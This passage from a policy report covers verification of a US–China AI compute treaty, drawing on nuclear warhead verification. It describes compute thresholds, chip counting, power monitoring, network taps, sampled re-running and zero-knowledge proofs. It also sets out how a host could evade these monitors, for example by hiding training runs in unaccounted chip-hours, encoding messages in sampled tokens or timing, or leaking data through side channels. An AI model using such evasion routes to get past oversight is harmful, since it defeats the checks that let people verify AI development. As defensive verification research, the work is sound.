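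Repeated measurements may weaken this protection. The X-ray method gives only one number at a time, which is too little to form a picture. But in March 2026 Fichtlscherer and colleagues used 1,030 simulated readings with 1% noise to reconstruct spheres made of one, two or three layers, much like the simplified warheads published after the Black Sea Experiment. They assumed that the objects were perfectly symmetrical and that the inspectors knew where the centre was, and they left out the foil, so the simulation does not show that inspectors could defeat the full method. Still, it suggests that a treaty should limit the number of readings, although more readings would help inspectors catch fakes.

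The bubble method should be less vulnerable, because every reading of a genuine warhead is about 1,000. But if the host measures its own warhead imprecisely, the preloads will be slightly wrong, and the errors could reveal information when inspectors test many warheads. Philippe and colleagues recommend that the host take many measurements beforehand to reduce this risk.

### The newest work

In May 2026 Kowitt and colleagues described an information barrier with no digital chips. They built it from about 500 simple components, such as resistors and transistors, that are big enough to X-ray or test individually. Only 15 carry the raw signal from the detector.

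The instrument sorts neutrons by how long they take to travel two metres. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons that would arrive about 56 millionths of a second after the pulse. The circuit counts the neutrons that arrive around that time and those that arrive in a later period, when uranium absorbs few. It shows each total on a row of lights and discards everything else. An extra sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness stays in the beam throughout, so the inspectors cannot work out how much uranium is in the object.

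The ratio between the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a real warhead, and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. The difference was about six times the measurement error. These results come from two days when the neutron source was steady. On another day its output varied by more than 15%.

The team has not yet tested plutonium, realistic warhead shapes or fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. Someone could also tamper with the detector, the cables or the power supply, which are outside the circuit the team simplified. One solution is for inspectors to supply several identical instruments and let the host take apart all but two. If the inspectors had tampered with two out of ten, the chance that those would be the two left intact is 1 in 45.

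Other researchers are working on records instead of measurements. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a software prototype that lets a state lock in declarations of where its warheads are and later prove that they comply with the treaty, without revealing the declarations themselves. A later section describes similar proofs for AI computation. Such software can show that a declaration follows the rules, but not that a container holds a warhead. Kowitt and colleagues also mention a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines a zero-knowledge protocol with machine learning.

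Inspectors have never used any of these systems to identify a warhead under a treaty. Kowitt and colleagues add that no state has even tried to prove to another, under an arms control agreement, that it has dismantled one. Past treaties did not require it. Mayhew argues that governments neglect the technology until they want a treaty, and may then lose interest before engineers finish developing it. His example is the Trilateral Initiative, which lost American and Russian political support before the technical and legal arrangements were complete.

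Mayhew and colleagues think governments may find it easier to start by tracking warheads without measuring them. A state would declare where its warheads were, and seals and sensors would show whether any container left the declared sites. Inspectors would not need to learn anything about the design, but they would have to trust that the containers held real warheads. In 2024, the UN General Assembly started a process to set up an expert group on verifying disarmament, which should begin work in 2027.

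## What would inspectors of an AI treaty need to see, and what would it give away?

Inspectors can use an instrument to check one narrow fact about a single warhead, but under an AI treaty they would have to judge an activity that lasts for weeks, in buildings where a lot of other work is going on.

Daley imagines a bargain between the United States and China in which each country declares its large training runs in advance. An undeclared run above a threshold of computation would break the agreement, and only computation on chips covered by the treaty would count towards that threshold. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A secretariat run by both countries would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for managed access if they did not match.

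Daley thinks such a bargain is most plausible while neither side can be sure that a small lead would become a lasting monopoly. A country that was ahead and expected to gain such a monopoly would do better to keep its training runs secret. Other countries would also have to cooperate, because they host chips and cloud services that either side could use.

### How long would a large run take?

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷.

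The length of a run depends on the number of chips, their top speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they achieve in practice:

seconds needed = operations ÷ (chips × top speed × utilisation)

A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second might average 40% of that, since it spends much of its time waiting for data. At that rate, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the run takes ten times as long.

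That speed matches the Ascend 950DT, the latest chip from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Epoch AI. American chips are much faster. NVIDIA gives its Rubin chip a top speed of 4 × 10¹⁵ when it stores each number in 16 bits, and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ when it uses a less precise 8-bit format. At 40% utilisation, the time needed to reach 10²⁶ operations is:

| Chip | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
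| Ascend 950DT, 8-bit | 29 days | 289 days |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 7 days | 72 days |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 40 hours | 17 days |

Faster chips also make a run easier to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin chips into a 100-megawatt data centre, so a 10-megawatt site could hold 4,000 of them and reach the threshold in about 41 days with 8-bit numbers. The same site filled with NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, would need almost five months.

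Inspectors would need to know something about the software to tell whether a run crossed the threshold, because counting chips and days is not enough. If 100,000 Rubin chips work on one model for five days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in the 16-bit format or 3 × 10²⁶ in the 8-bit format. The 16-bit run would be legal without a declaration and the 8-bit run would be a violation, although the building, chips and dates are the same.

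### What each kind of evidence reveals

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' work into four tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers had produced the declared models in the way they claimed, and that the models, data and code had the properties the treaty required. They would also have to account for all computing in known data centres, and check that nobody had hidden other data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Daley's agreement places no conditions on what a model can do, so its inspectors would largely avoid the second task.

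Accounting for known data centres resembles the IAEA's accounting for uranium. Both become difficult at large sites, where a small percentage of the total can be a significant amount. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 4 million chip-hours on Rubin chips with 8-bit numbers. A company with 100,000 of these chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors could explain 99.5% of that time, the remaining 0.5% would be enough for a secret run above the threshold, so they would want detailed records as well as yearly totals.

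The table lists the main kinds of evidence they might ask for.

| Evidence | What it would show about compliance | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The most computation the owner could do | Shortages, smuggling, how fast the country could expand |
| Location of chips | Whether declared chips are still in their declared places | Sites that do secret work, and where to attack them |
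| Power use | Whether the chips are busy, and roughly how busy | Dates of large experiments, breakdowns, spare capacity |
| Network links | Whether chips or sites could work on one run together | How a company builds its clusters, and which cables matter most |
| Utilisation | How much computation the chips did | How efficient a company's methods are, and how often it runs experiments |
| Training code and data | What the chips were computing, and how many operations it took | Training methods, customers' data, military purposes |
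| Model weights | Whether the finished model is the one the owner declared | The entire model |

Even a list of chips can reveal something valuable. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and that the main limit on production is a shortage of fast stacked memory. The Ascend 950DT needs this memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make about 240,000 of these chips with Chinese memory and another 80,000 with smuggled memory, but says the exact mix of chips is uncertain. American inspectors who counted the 950DTs in China's data centres could replace much of this guesswork with a real number. By allowing the count, China would help Washington find out how well US export restrictions are slowing the Chinese chip industry.

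Power records are weaker evidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power use if a government were trying to disguise the work. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, say that even detailed data on hardware use seldom identifies the work reliably, even when no one is hiding it. A rival could still use power records to learn when a laboratory was busy and how often its equipment failed.

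Small disclosures also reveal more as they accumulate. Daley points out that a series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. An intelligence agency could combine the reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers, and reanalyse them years later with better AI. Some of this information, such as the start of a very large run, is what the agreement is supposed to provide, but the rest is collateral intelligence.

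Inspectors would also see the work of many organisations that do not build the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. To make sure nobody was training a large model on the rest, inspectors would have to check computers that serve organisations such as banks, hospitals and government departments.

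*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving inspectors almost everything in the table. American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies could move around freely and read messages, work logs and code, but not change anything. The article argues that governments could do this now, without waiting years for technology that protects secrets. This access would probably make a large secret run very hard to organise inside those companies. But the proposal is meant for a joint slowdown, in which each side might gain less from the other's methods. Under Daley's agreement both countries would still be racing, so each would have good reason to refuse such access.

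### Why AI secrets are harder to protect

The IAEA can tell when uranium is missing because the same uranium cannot be in two places. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so counting the owner's files would not reveal the theft. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The thief would need chips to run the model but would not have to repeat the training, which Harack and colleagues reported in 2025 could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A stolen warhead design, by contrast, is of little use to a state that has no plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

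An inspector could remember the important part of a training method without copying anything. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies use a great deal of computation on experiments to find out which training recipes work best. A rival who learned the answer could skip many of those experiments. The company would then lose its lead, and the disclosure could not be reversed.

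A leaked method could also weaken the treaty if it let the rival train a better model with the same computation, because the rival could then make more progress without crossing the threshold. Protecting the method would therefore help the treaty as well as the host, as Germany argued about centrifuge designs.

Companies might be more willing to show their code after a year or two, when competitors had moved on. That would usually be too late for Daley's purpose. He argues that inspectors who discover a training run after the developer has trained and copied the model provide information but no warning. To give warning, they would need to learn about the run while it was still going on, when its methods were most valuable.

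Spies can steal secrets from a data centre without an inspection. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone said it had learned of an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. It did not name the company, so it is hard to judge how serious the loss was. Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors cannot give away a secret to a rival whose spies already have it. But a company seldom knows what its rivals have stolen, and would be unwise to assume that they have everything.

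### Data centres as military targets

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI attributes damage at a third, in Bahrain, to debris from a nearby strike. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had hit the Bahrain site on purpose, to "identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Fortune also noted that the US military does some of its computing on Amazon's systems, including running Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work. It is not known whether the strikes affected any of that computing.

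The drones damaged the buildings and cut off power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The United States later attacked a data centre in Iran. Egypt Independent counted at least five data centres that the two countries had hit in the Gulf region, and described physical attacks on them as new in 2026.

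Data centres for the most advanced AI use hundreds of megawatts and have known addresses, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Iran found Amazon's buildings without inspectors. Outsiders are less likely to know what happens inside. An inspector might learn which hall runs an army's models, which transformers supply it and whether the cooling system has a spare pump. Brookings notes that an attacker can put a large cluster out of action by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. A saboteur with a plan of the site could target one of these without having to destroy the building.

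A data centre's location is more sensitive when its chips belong to the armed forces. Harack and colleagues expect that a military that depends on AI will not want a rival to know where all its chips are, since this could help the rival plan a cyberattack or an air strike. They advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors could visit later without seeing it. This would protect the secrets of a nearby weapons laboratory, for example, but inspectors would still learn where the data centre is. Iran has the same difficulty with its enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it cannot let inspectors check without revealing where it is.

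Most American and Chinese data centres will be in their home countries, which Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes as some protection. Being there would help against a regional power with drones, but less in a war between the United States and China, whose missiles can reach each other's territory.

### What a compute threshold misses

A count of declared chips would miss any undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers using public sources had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

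Small data centres are hard to find because they look like ordinary buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips needs a row of tall cooling towers, which is unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. A program that searched satellite pictures found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones. This was a single test with public data, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the test did not include anyone trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined state could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

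A developer could also split a run across several sites. Ten data centres with 1,000 Rubin chips each would use only 2.5 megawatts apiece. Together they would reach 10²⁶ operations in 17 days with 8-bit numbers if they lost no efficiency, or in 33 days if slow connections halved their efficiency. Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centres, and Harack and colleagues assume that developers can do this with little loss. The sites might belong to different companies or be in different countries. To add up their computation, inspectors would have to know that the sites were all training the same model, which means examining their network traffic or code.

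A fixed threshold also allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed for a certain level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could achieve with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations what once took 10²⁶, without having to declare it. Even among models of the same period, computation is only loosely related to ability. Transformer reports that Grok 4, despite its record amount of training data, was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people suspected its developer lacked other companies' improved methods.

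Governments could lower the threshold as training became more efficient, but inspectors would then have to check many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. Most of the additional sites would have nothing to do with advanced AI, but inspecting them could still reveal their owners' secrets.

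Existing proposals set limits on training compute that differ by a factor of a thousand. Two of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above 10²⁷ operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban it above 10²⁴ to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. A container with 100 H100 chips could reach the lower limit in about five months using 8-bit numbers, so inspectors enforcing it would have to search for containers as well as data centres.

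A developer can also make an existing model more useful without training a new one. Some models give better answers when they spend more computation on each question, and a company with more chips can run more copies at once. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities this way without a training run to declare.

This use of computation, called inference, is growing quickly. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Forecasters disagree about whether inference will overtake training. McKinsey, a consultancy cited by Brookings, projects that inference will use more energy than training from 2027. Brookings also cites a 2025 report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, which found the trend unclear because higher demand might encourage companies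 to train larger models.

A treaty could limit inference too, but inspectors would then need to monitor how people use AI as well as how companies build it. They might have to distinguish a company's customer service from a military planning system running on the same chips. The most direct evidence would be users' questions and the answers they receive, which could include medical records, business plans and the work of intelligence analysts. Daley defends a training threshold for now, but expects governments would have to change what they monitor as the technology develops.

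## How could a data centre be checked without exposing its models?

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. They do not need a copy of the model or an understanding of how its developer built it. A machine could work out the answer from secret records and release nothing else, as an information barrier does for a warhead. Engineers have designed such systems for data centres and tested some of the parts, but nobody has put a complete one into service.

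Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people. Each could be enough on its own to verify compliance if governments developed it fully, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected logs of their own work | One side may not trust the other's chip makers |
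| Network taps | Devices intercept data that passes between chips, and a computer compares it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total computation, and inspectors re-run samples of declared work | Probably needs a separate computer cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Fails if the few people who know are loyal |
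| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that a state could evade the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Governments could start using the other three layers with little preparation.

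### Counting chips and limiting cables

The host reveals least when other governments watch from outside, because it doesn't have to cooperate. But satellites reliably detect only large data centres, and they cannot show what the chips are computing.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. The host would reveal how many chips it has and where they are, but not what it uses them for. These measures are the closest equivalent to the IAEA's cameras and seals, and they need no new technology.

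Counting chips shows how much computing a country could do, but not whether it is training a model. Inspectors with access to the cables could make training harder, without reading any code, by limiting how fast groups of chips can send data to each other. Chips that train a model together keep exchanging very large updates to its weights, while a model that answers questions sends out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything else. If each group could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending one update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours.

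However, developers can compress the updates. One team compressed them to about 0.03 bytes per weight while training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. That much compression would reduce the 28 hours to less than one. It is unclear how well this works for the largest models.

### Measuring electricity

Scher and Thiergart doubted that power use would expose a disguised computing job. They thought detection would be more likely if inspectors could briefly see the code and learn what known jobs look like on the same chips.

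*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports a test that supports this idea. A monitor compared the current flowing into an AI chip with a reference recording of the declared work. It flagged 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training and caught all 188 hidden episodes, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per chip, monitoring a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. The method can also fail without warning if the reference recording is corrupt, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording.

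Power meters can also give a rough total of the computation done at a whole site. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of estimating computation from power to within 10%. At a site with 100,000 Rubin chips, 10% of a year's computation is enough for about 22 runs of 10²⁶ operations each, using 8-bit numbers, so inspectors would also need better evidence.

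### What a chip can certify

Many AI chips can already produce an attestation, which is a signed message about the chip's identity and software. The chip signs the message with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that attestation can confirm that a chip is a genuine NVIDIA product with the latest security updates. A related technology, confidential computing, creates a sealed area inside the chip and lets outsiders check what code is running there without seeing the data.

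A chip could also certify roughly where it is. Trusted servers would send it a question and time the signed reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a thousandth of a second, so if the signal travels there and back within five thousandths, the chip cannot be more than about 500 km away. Scher and Thiergart note that this might reveal only a general location. Armed forces that fear an attack on their data centres might prefer this method to a visit from inspectors.

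All of this depends on the key staying secret, because a host that extracts it can sign false statements from anywhere. The manufacturer is another weak point. China would have to believe that NVIDIA had not given copies of the keys to the US government, and the United States would have to believe that Huawei had not given copies to the Chinese government. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart described a separate security processor that engineers could attach to existing chips, in an enclosure that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They thought one version could be ready in less than two years, but none appears to be in service.

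### Fingerprinting the traffic

Inspectors could monitor a data centre's cables instead of its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for every link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of the data that passes through it. A hash is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the data can compute the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the host keeps the data. If the inspectors later ask to check a particular message, the host cannot substitute another, because the hashes would not match.

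The gateway also has to stop the host from sending coded messages that the hashes would miss. The host could encode information in the timing of each data packet, or in the parts of a packet that computers use for addressing. The gateway therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the free parts with random numbers. To prevent either side from hiding a message in those numbers, each side picks a number and locks it in before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

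This would not stop a host from training a secret model inside the building, but it would make it hard to get the model out. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from the American research group MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), warns that someone might still get data past the taps. Computers give off radio waves and heat and can send signals through power lines, and an employee could carry out a drive. The gateway is therefore useful only if guards and sensors control everything else that leaves the building.

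### Re-running samples of the work

Hashes can show that the host has not changed its records, but not that the records were true in the first place. A machine has to repeat some of the work to test that. Scher and Thiergart trace this idea partly to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, who proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, so that inspectors could check whether the snapshots fit the host's declared training run. Researchers have since worked out how to do this with equipment added to existing data centres, and by 2026 they had mostly agreed on a basic design, according to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

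A more detailed version appears in a working paper by Cankaya, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. A check would go roughly like this:

1. Network taps hash the data going into and out of the host's computers. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the host stores the original data.
2. The host declares which jobs produced the data. It also commits to hashes of the models and code, so that it cannot change them later.
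3. The inspectors choose some records at random. The host could not have known which ones they would choose.
4. The host loads the originals into a sealed computer cluster that has no connection to the outside. The cluster hashes them and confirms that they match the hashes from step 1.
5. The cluster runs each job again and compares the result with the record.
6. Only an answer in an agreed form leaves the cluster, such as "match" or "no match".

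The secret data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. To check a long training run, the cluster could start from one saved snapshot, repeat a short stretch of the training and confirm that it reaches the next snapshot.

The sample can be small. In the earlier example of a data centre with 100,000 Rubin chips, a secret run could fit into 0.5% of the year's 876 million chip-hours. Suppose each record covers one chip-hour and the host hides the run behind invented jobs. A random record then has a 99.5% chance of being true. The chance that 600 random records are all true is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors who repeated 600 chip-hours of work would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

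Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of finding misreporting if 0.1% of the records were false. That chance depends on the share of false records, but hardly at all on the size of the data centre.

The host might spread its secret run over the whole year, using about 500 chips at a time. If the inspectors checked ten records a day, they would have a 95% chance of detecting the run by day 60, when it would be less than a fifth complete. That would leave time for the early warning that Daley considers essential.

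These figures assume that every chip-hour has a record and that the cluster detects every false record. The host could also overstate how long a job took, for instance by reporting ten hours for a job that needed six and using the other four for training. Re-running the job would show how long it should have taken. The inspectors would still need an independent count of the chips, because re-running jobs cannot reveal work on chips they do not know about.

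### How much could leak?

A "match" or "no match" answer contains at most one bit of information, so 600 answers a year contain at most 600 bits. A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains 8 trillion bits. Extracting the whole model at that rate would take about 13 billion years.

A training method contains much less information than a model, though, and one bit is enough to answer a question such as "does this company use synthetic data?" The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance. If the only question is whether a record is accurate, and an honest host nearly always passes, inspectors learn almost nothing new from the answers.

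Daley uses "filterability" to mean that a monitoring channel separates evidence of compliance from other secrets in a way the host can check. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says this work does not establish filterability for a whole treaty against a hostile state. He recommends testing what inspectors could learn from repeated questions and from combining the answers with other sources.

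The host could also use the gateway to smuggle out the results of secret work. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the host could select words that encode a hidden message. Re-running the answer with the same random numbers would expose most of this, but chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so the comparison has to allow small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from an earlier experiment that this allowance would let the host hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could send out 40 million hidden bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

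This worst case assumes that every chip is answering questions and the host controls every answer. The solution is to make the computation repeat exactly. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this for one of its leading models, apparently with little loss of speed. Without rounding differences, the host would have to rely on much slower methods. For example, it could pretend that a chip had failed partway through an answer and use the stopping point as a code. At normal failure rates, this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

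### When the answer is unclear

Limiting the output protects secrets but makes mistakes harder to investigate. Suppose hardware or software faults cause one honest record in 1,000 not to match. In a sample of 600, an honest host would have a 45% chance of at least one mismatch. As with an information barrier, inspectors would see only the result and could not look for the cause.

Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation. But accepting every mismatch as a fault would give cheats an easy excuse. Cankaya suggests that the two sides measure how often false alarms happen and agree in advance on stages of further disclosure. They might first repeat the job on another machine, for instance, then check related records, and finally let a few people read the logs. Nobody has yet worked out these stages in detail. The stages would also give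 a dishonest inspectorate a reason to exaggerate its doubts, since each one would reveal more.

### Who makes the checking device?

As with an information barrier, the host could rig the equipment to hide violations, and the inspectors could rig it to steal secrets. In Cankaya's plan, neither side trusts a chip it did not make at home, even after examining it.

The gateway avoids this problem by letting each side monitor the other's devices. The inspectors supply the processor that computes the hashes, so they can trust the results. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, sits on the cable that carries the hashes away and gives the host an identical copy of the signal. The host has the original data, so it can compute the hashes itself and confirm that the processor sent nothing else.

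The processor might still hide a message in the timing of its signals, so the host adds its own device to even out the timing. Another splitter lets the inspectors check that this device has not changed the hashes. Both sides then have to trust only the splitters and cables, which have no software and are simple enough to inspect. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the taps' logic could also be simple enough to examine physically if the complicated analysis were done elsewhere.

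The sealed cluster does the complicated analysis. It is harder to protect because it needs powerful chips to re-run large models. Cankaya would surround these chips with small, simple devices that compare the results and control what leaves. Several machines from different sources would repeat the same calculation, so that a rigged machine would give a different result from the others. The cluster would also have to erase its memory between jobs. In a first test, the engineering company Amodo Design took about a day to erase a rack of computers in a way it could prove, but seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

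### Could mathematics replace the sealed cluster?

A host could use zero-knowledge proofs instead of the cluster. The host's own computers would produce a certificate that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing the model. The inspectors could check the certificate on an ordinary computer, so nobody would have to trust a jointly owned machine.

The difficulty is that the certificates take a long time to produce. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that with the most efficient earlier system, a proof took 71 to 93 times as long as the model took to process a prompt. That proof also covered a simplified version of the model, not the one that companies run. Song's system works with the real model and checks random parts of the calculation. For a small model with 0.6 billion weights, one proof took about 450 seconds to produce, and checking a proof of the same size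 took about a hundredth of a second.

At Song's standard settings, the check could pass even if nearly half of the calculation were wrong. Reducing that share to a tenth would require about 6.6 times the resources for each proof. Song has not yet finished the mathematical argument that this version keeps everything hidden.

Song designed the system for customers who suspect that an AI company is secretly giving them a cheaper model. Under a treaty, it could show that an approved model had produced an answer, but not which chips ran the model or what the other chips were doing. Inspectors would still need to count chips and monitor cables.

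Some rules also depend on judgements that a computer cannot make alone, such as whether an expert would find a model's advice on making a virus dangerous. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can work for every calculation that relies on an outside source of answers. To check such an answer, the inspector may have to put the same question to the expert, and the question can contain the secret. The paper proposes that the expert sign each answer, so that the host can prove it has genuine answers without showing them. But the expert still sees the secret, and both sides have to trust the expert to sign only honest answers.

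### Letting people in

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more physical access. For example, inspectors can count chips by hand when the chips do not yet support location checks. This argument is convincing for equipment, since an inspector who counts racks and traces cables learns little about the models, but less convincing for software. If no sealed cluster exists, someone has to read the code or the logs to find out what a job was for, and may remember a valuable training method. Scher and Thiergart also assume that governments are strongly committed to an agreement, so they do not show that a reluctant host would accept such visits.

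*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a compromise based on company audits. Each AI company would log all its computing, including who ran each job, on which chips and with what code and data. Perhaps every two weeks, it would publish only the share of computing that went to each broad purpose, such as serving customers or making models more capable. An outside auditor would check the figures. The auditor could see much more than rivals, who would see a few percentages and short descriptions of some projects.

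Dean and Larsen think that their basic method would be too easy to cheat, but that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to mislead the auditor. If that means 6% of all computing, a company with 100,000 Rubin chips could still hide about 13 runs of 10²⁶ operations a year. The method therefore suits an agreement to slow down research in general better than a ban on individual training runs.

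### What works today?

Inspectors could start counting chips, installing cameras and interviewing staff now. Attestation is commercially available, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a powerful state. The other methods are still experimental. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME article from August, describes the engineers working on the technology as a small group. The wider research field is larger, and in May more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on collecting evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

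Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their gateway in software but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They expect specialised hardware to reach that speed, since companies already use similar equipment at much higher speeds than the simulation's. A demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya hopes a complete system will cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

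Amodo also publishes a progress report on re-running. According to Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology itself, Amodo found that the algorithms had improved significantly but that most of the work needed to use them in a real data centre was behind schedule. The delayed work included securing the sealed cluster and checking that technicians had installed the taps correctly. Nobody had started testing the re-running system against skilled attackers.

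Lucid Computing plans to fill part of this gap with an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The company will install its equipment on 16 H100 chips that are doing real work, and the institute will try to defeat the equipment. The institute will choose its tests without showing them to the company in advance, and both will publish the results even if the system fails. Lucid Computing says the project will not produce a system good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips.

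For now, a ban on training would be easier to check than a limit on it. The blogger David (in Somerville), who reviewed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (1 December 2026), concluded that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. An inspector can confirm that a building's chips are switched off without learning anything about the models. But hospitals, banks and other customers would also lose access to those chips. Better verification tools could let the data centres reopen.

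## Who should inspect, and to whom should they report?

A machine that outputs only "match" or "no match" could protect most of a data centre's secrets. People would still have to choose which records to test, investigate any mismatches and decide which governments to tell. A host might accept a check from one group of officials and refuse the same check from another. Governments could inspect each other, give the work to an existing international body or set up a new one.

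### Who inspected under past treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues took their 99 compliance mechanisms from a database of 33 treaties at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. International bodies supplied the inspectors in nearly half of the cases under multilateral treaties, but in only 4.9% of those under bilateral treaties.

International bodies also used remote monitoring, such as cameras, seals and seismic stations, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Two-party treaties did more to protect "national technical means", which are each state's own satellites and sensors. They contain all ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with these tools, and all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI treaty among many states should protect these tools too, which would be new.

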